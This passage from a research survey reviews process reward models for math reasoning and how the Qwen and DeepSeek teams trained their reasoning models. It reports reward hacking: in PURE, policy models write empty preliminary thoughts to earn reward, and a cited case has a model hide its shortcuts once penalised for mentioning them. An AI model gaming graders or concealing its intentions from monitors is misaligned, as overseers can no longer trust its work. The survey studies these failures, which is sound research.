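| Method of choosing | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8, 7B solver | Best-of-8, 72B solver | Best-of-64, 7B solver |
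|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 66.2 | 70.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6 | 69.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 38.9 | 68.9 | 70.8 | 60.5 |

The answer-trained model scored half as high as the 72-billion-parameter PRM on ProcessBench but was about as good at choosing answers. This fits the team's argument that best-of-N results are weak evidence of a model's ability to check steps. It also means that someone who only wants correct answers has little reason to prefer the PRM, which required far more elaborate labels.

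However, the answer-trained model's lead at best-of-64 depends on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, where that model picked 11 right answers and the PRM picked seven. Without AIME, the PRM would lead by 66.3 to 65.3. The smaller PRM fell short more clearly, losing to majority voting both at best-of-64 and when it graded the 72-billion-parameter solver. This suggests that a small PRM has trouble supervising a much larger model.

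A PRM can also guide a solution while a model is writing it, which an outcome model isn't designed to do. The team had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate eight versions of each step and kept the one that the PRM scored highest. With the 72-billion-parameter PRM, average accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when the answer-trained model chose among eight complete solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a correct step isn't always a useful one. A value model may be better suited to search because it predicts whether a step will lead to the answer. Monte Carlo labels estimate the same thing, which makes them unreliable for finding errors but could be an advantage in search.

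The paper lists how best to use PRMs in reinforcement learning as an open question, and none of its experiments used PRM scores to train a solver.

### PRMs that reason before scoring

Qwen's PRMs read a step and output a number without writing any checks. *Process Reward Models That Think (2025)* calls such models discriminative and says they use a fixed amount of computation for each judgment. A generative PRM writes an analysis before giving a verdict, so it can use more computation by writing a longer analysis or by writing several and combining their verdicts.

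She, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *R-PRM*, using the human labels in PRM800K. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write analyses of the labeled steps, kept those whose verdicts matched the human label, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to imitate them. They then trained it to prefer analyses that ended in the right verdict over those that didn't. The resulting model scored 70.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen team's PRM trained directly on PRM800K. Reasoning doesn't account for all of the gain, since R-PRM also learned from a much larger model's analyses and averaged ten verdicts per step.

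One of their examples asks for the smallest two-digit prime that doesn't form another prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. The solution skips 19 and gives 23, whose reversal, 32, isn't prime either. Its statements about 23 are all true, but 23 isn't the smallest such number. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave the faulty step a score of 0.99. R-PRM gave it 0.05, with an analysis noting that the solution hadn't checked the primes in order.

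Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B still scored higher than R-PRM on ProcessBench overall, 73.5 to 70.4. R-PRM scored higher on PRMBench (66.8 to 65.5), at best-of-8 (49.6 to 48.0) and in step-by-step search (49.4 to 46.8). The best-of-8 and search scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further by having the PRM write and run Python code to check each step. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one analysis per step and 80.5 with eight. Qwen's PRM, which has ten times as many parameters, scored 78.3. A version of their model trained on the same data but without the written analysis or code scored 60.0. Most of the improvement came from the analysis, because a model trained to reason in words alone reached 78.8 with eight analyses per step, less than two points below the version with code.

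The gains were concentrated on harder problems. In the extended version of the paper, *GenPRM* (2025), the model with eight analyses scored 76.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with 71.1 for Qwen's larger PRM, but on GSM8K it scored 81.0, compared with 87.3 for Qwen's model. Zhao and colleagues also found that when computation was limited, sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than using the computation for grading.

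GenPRM kept the Qwen team's consensus filter, which removed about 51% of its candidate data, but changed the Monte Carlo labels. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that many wrong steps still had some successful continuations and so got a hard label of 1. They divided the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and called the step correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. If continuations succeed 80% of the time before a step and 30% afterwards, the ratio is 0.375, so the step counts as wrong even though its hard label would be 1.

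This raised the single-analysis score from 73.2 to 75.2, but a cutoff that required a ratio of at least 1 lowered it to 72.3, below the score for hard labels. The Qwen team's advice to use hard labels is therefore still sound when the alternative is soft labels, but it may be better to use the same continuations to measure how much each step changes the chance of success.

By September 2026, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was still a strong baseline among PRMs that score steps directly. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, compared it with their own method, which treats a solution as being in either a valid or an invalid state after each step. Their PRM estimates the chance α that a step breaks a valid solution and the chance β that it repairs an invalid one. If p is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability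 afterwards is:

p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

With p at 0.9, α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the probability falls to 0.73. The probability after the last step depends on every earlier α and β, so a label for the final answer can help train the model to judge every step. Gan and colleagues combined a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of final-answer labels.

Qwen's PRM scored higher overall on ProcessBench, 70.5 to 65.8, but the new model did better on the MATH portion. Qwen's PRM had 7 billion parameters to the new model's 4 billion and was trained on many more step labels. The comparison included no PRM that reasons before scoring. The new model was better at guiding search. In the widest search tested, on 500 MATH problems, 79.8% of answers were correct with the new model, compared with 75.8% with Qwen's PRM.

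Gan and colleagues also trained their model on answer labels alone. Its average best-of-N accuracy barely fell, from 74.4 to 74.2, but its ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 56.2. This tests the Qwen team's claim about best-of-N more directly than comparing models built in different ways. The result supports the claim, since the grader became much worse at finding wrong steps while choosing final answers almost as well.

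## The QwQ models and the return to outcome rewards, 2024 to 2026

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues left open how best to use PRMs in reinforcement learning. Two months later, the Qwen team released QwQ-32B, a reasoning model whose training in mathematics rewarded only correct final answers.

### What links the PRMs to QwQ

QwQ is a series of Qwen models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The first, QwQ-32B-Preview, was available by 27 November 2024. That day, Willison (2024) linked to it in *QwQ* and called it clearly inspired by OpenAI's o1. Qwen's release post reported scores of 50.0% on AIME and 90.6% on 500 problems from MATH, and warned that the model could get stuck in circular reasoning. The post doesn't explain how the team trained the model, but its last paragraph lists the team's research areas, starting with "process reward models that shape learning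 patterns". This shows that the team was studying PRMs at the time, but not that it used one to train the preview.

The same researchers worked on the QwQ models and the process reward models (PRMs). Chujie Zheng, the first author of ProcessBench, writes on his personal page that he joined Qwen in October 2024 and built the QwQ series, ProcessBench and the two PRMs. Zhenru Zhang, the first author of the January paper, lists both QwQ models among the releases of those months, along with Qwen2.5-Math-RM, ProcessBench and the PRMs.

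The preview came out before either PRM paper. The team could still have used an unreleased PRM, but it doesn't say in any known public document that a PRM helped train either QwQ model. The team did document using the preview in its PRM research, where it tested the model as a critic on ProcessBench.

The mathematical work probably reached QwQ-32B through its base model. According to Alibaba (2025), the team built QwQ-32B on Qwen2.5-32B, a general model, rather than on Qwen2.5-Math. But the team had used Qwen2.5-Math's training data to pretrain the general Qwen2.5 models and filtered synthetic data with Qwen2-Math-RM-72B, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-Math-RM. The mathematical reward model most clearly linked to QwQ therefore scored whole solutions.

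### How Qwen trained QwQ-32B

Qwen describes the training briefly in its March 2025 release post. The team began with a "cold-start checkpoint", which usually means a model that has already learned to imitate examples of long reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning in two stages:

1. The first stage covered only mathematics and code. A verifier checked the final answer to each mathematics problem, and a server ran each program against a set of tests. The team used these checks "rather than relying on traditional reward models".
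2. The second, shorter stage covered general abilities such as following instructions and acting as an agent. Here the rewards came from a general reward model and some rule-based verifiers. The team reports that these abilities improved without a significant drop in mathematics or coding.

For Qwen2.5-Math, the team had combined the verifier's result with a score from a learned model, so two solutions with the right answer could earn different rewards. In QwQ-32B's first stage, a solution that reached the right answer only because its errors cancelled out would earn the same reward as a flawless one.

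Three months earlier, the team had warned in the ProcessBench paper that rule-based RL would often reward flawed reasoning. The release post doesn't mention that warning or explain the choice. The two positions are compatible, because a verifier that does not detect bad steps may still provide a better training signal than a learned grader that the model can exploit.

The post also doesn't give the source of the cold-start examples. A PRM could have helped select them, as the outcome reward model had selected solutions for Qwen2.5-Math to imitate, but nothing the team has published suggests that one did. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without mentioning a PRM.

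Qwen described QwQ-32B's performance as comparable to DeepSeek-R1's, which has 671 billion parameters. In *The Future of Qwen*, a talk at a developer conference, Lin (2025) said that reinforcement learning had raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from about 65 to 80. He gave this as an example of how to build a model like QwQ. The starting score was already well above the preview's 50, which suggests that much of the model's ability came from its base model and cold-start training.

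### Why DeepSeek decided against PRMs

The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, the same month as the Qwen team's PRM paper. DeepSeek also relied on rule-based rewards for reasoning, and it listed PRMs among the methods that had not worked, for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Finally, a model in training will learn to exploit a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek accepted that PRMs can help rank finished answers or guide a search, but thought the benefit in large-scale RL was too small to justify the extra computation.

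The Qwen team's own results support the point about automatic labels, since its first PRMs failed because of them. One of Qwen's demonstrations of QwQ-32B-Preview illustrates the difficulty of defining and judging steps. The problem is to add one pair of parentheses to this equation to make it true:

1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 479

The model tries one placement after another. It evaluates the same unsuccessful placement three times, getting 275 each time, and twice tries expressions with two pairs of parentheses, which the problem doesn't allow. Eventually it finds the solution:

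1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9 = 1 + 406 + 72 = 479

A PRM would have to label the attempts with two pairs as either errors or harmless exploration, and label an accurate calculation that doesn't help solve the problem as either a good step or a bad one. ProcessBench requires models to identify the first wrong step, which suits a polished solution better than a record of trial and error. A verifier doesn't need these labels because it checks only the last line.

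### Process rewards in reinforcement learning

To address these obstacles, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced PRIME in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. PRIME keeps retraining its reward model as the policy model changes, using only final answers, whereas an ordinary PRM would require new step labels at every stage.

Its reward model is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy model. A second copy, the reference model, stays fixed. The reward for each token is:

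reward = β × log( probability under the reward model / probability under the reference model )

In the experiments, β was 0.05. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the reward model's probability is 0.15 instead, the reward is about −0.035. The two models start out identical, so every token's reward is initially zero.

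In PRIME, the token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution. Training raises that score when the final answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong, which also changes the rewards of individual tokens. PRIME then combines the token rewards with the verifier's reward to train the policy model.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 solutions, then compared further training with PRIME against the same training with only the verifier. After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0 on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The paper gives an average of 36.9 for the verifier-only model, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1, so PRIME led by about 3 points, not 4. PRIME also needed 40% as many updates to reach the same reward in training. After 592 updates, it averaged 48.9 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, compared with 43.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct,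 which had learned from about ten times as many fine-tuning examples and a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

The experiments also support DeepSeek's concern about exploitation. When Cui and colleagues kept the reward model fixed, it became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones as the policy model changed, but it improved when they kept updating it. PRIME shows that spreading the credit for a final answer across a solution can speed up learning. It is weak evidence for rewarding correct steps, because no one labels the steps as right or wrong.

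PURE, a method from Cheng, Li and colleagues in 2025, is a closer test. They trained a PRM on the human step labels in PRM800K and used its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RL normally sums the rewards for all remaining steps, which can favor a long solution with one bad step over a shorter sound one. For example, a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 has a higher sum than one with three steps that each score 0.8, 2.8 to 2.4. PURE uses the lowest step score instead, so the second solution ranks higher, 0.8 to 0.1.

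Summing the PRM's scores made training collapse almost immediately. Taking their minimum made it more stable but did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the grader instead of doing the task. With only the PRM's scores as reward, the policy model eventually learned to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem, or to give responses with almost no steps. Adding a verifier for about a tenth of the problems reduced the hacking.

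| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM and some verifier rewards | 20.0 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 53.3 |
| PRM only | 16.7 | 81.8 | 60.0 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| Verifier only | 23.3 | 79.4 | 60.0 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 48.3 |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3 for the PRM-only model, but its five scores average 48.3, the same as with the verifier alone. The combined method's lead comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, where it solved 33 of the 40 problems and the other two methods each solved 24. Without AMC, all three averages are between 45.3 and 46.0. PURE therefore shows that a PRM can roughly match a verifier while using far fewer known answers, which would be useful where answers are scarce. It doesn't show that rewarding steps produces a better solver when answers are plentiful.

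A separate PRM may also become less useful as solvers improve. When Feng and colleagues tested existing PRMs on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the PRMs were worse than majority voting at choosing among them. That study and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* both found that models trained only on answers can also learn to find wrong steps. But QwQ-32B judged its own olympiad solutions poorly, so a strong solver isn't always a reliable checker.

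### Doubts about experiments on Qwen2.5 models

PRIME, PURE and the FAPO experiments on flawed solutions all trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two findings from 2025 make it harder to generalize from such experiments.

First, the model seems to have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It did not do so for any problem in a newer set published after Qwen2.5. A higher score on MATH-500 after training may therefore partly reflect better recall.

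Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve even when the rewards are meaningless. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, reported that rewarding its solutions at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards generally did not help Llama or OLMo models.

A likely explanation is that training reinforced a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even when it can't run it, and its solutions tend to be more accurate when they include code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, meaningless rewards increased the share of solutions that used code from about 65% to more than 90%. Rulin Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's limit on how much the model may change in one update, which can favor already common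 behavior even when the rewards carry no information.

These findings most weaken claims based on how much a model improved over its starting point. PRIME and PURE also compared different rewards on the same model, so memorized problems and a habit of writing code can't explain all of the differences between the rewards. But those differences were small, and they might not appear in a model with other habits. When Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, accurate rewards improved Qwen's performance, but random ones did not reliably do so.

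### A safety cost of grading the reasoning

Lightman and colleagues had argued that rewarding steps is safer because it encourages reasoning that people endorse. But a model rewarded this way can also change its written reasoning without changing its behavior.

On 13 October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that during one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

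The penalty did not grade mathematical steps, and when the rest of a solution depends on a multiplication, a model can't hide an error in it as easily as it can hide an intention to take a shortcut. The concern applies most to reasoning models like QwQ, because people might want to monitor their long explorations. A PRM used only to check finished solutions doesn't affect that reasoning, but one used as a training reward rewards the model for writing whatever the PRM scores highly. The step-skipping in FAPO's experiments was a mathematical example of this.

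### What Lin has said

Lin has spoken and written about reinforcement learning under his own name, but he doesn't mention PRMs in his 2025 talk or in the essay he published after leaving Alibaba. No personal statement from him about PRMs is known.

In that essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* (2026), he argues that the first reasoning models showed that large-scale RL needs feedback that is "deterministic, stable, and scalable". Mathematics and code became central, he writes, because their rewards, unlike those based on general human preferences, let a model optimize for "correctness rather than plausibility". His argument supports the approach used in QwQ-32B, although a verifier measures only whether the answer is correct.

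Lin thinks reward hacking remains a risk even with verifiable rewards, and he calls it the hardest challenge in training agents, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps. A model with a search engine might look up the answers during training, and a coding agent might find the solution in a later version of the project it is working on. A rule-based check would accept the answer in either case. He therefore expects the next serious obstacles to include designing training environments, making evaluation more robust and preventing cheating.

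His interest in agents predates the essay. He ended the 2025 talk by saying, "we are moving from the era of training models to training agents". In a January 2026 keynote, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he described a similar change in coding, from competition problems with a single answer to software projects in which a model must repeatedly inspect files and respond to what it finds. At the same event, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he said that RL was still in its early days and that developers had not yet fully scaled it up. He was more worried about models doing the wrong thing, a risk he called "behavioral safety", than about them saying it.

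In the essay, Lin also questions long reasoning for its own sake. He considers good thinking to be whatever best helps a model keep acting effectively, and says a long visible chain of reasoning may be a sign that the model is failing to prioritize. This standard is closer to what a value model measures than to what a PRM measures. A mistaken guess could be useful by it if the guess leads an agent to run a revealing test, even though a PRM would mark that step wrong.
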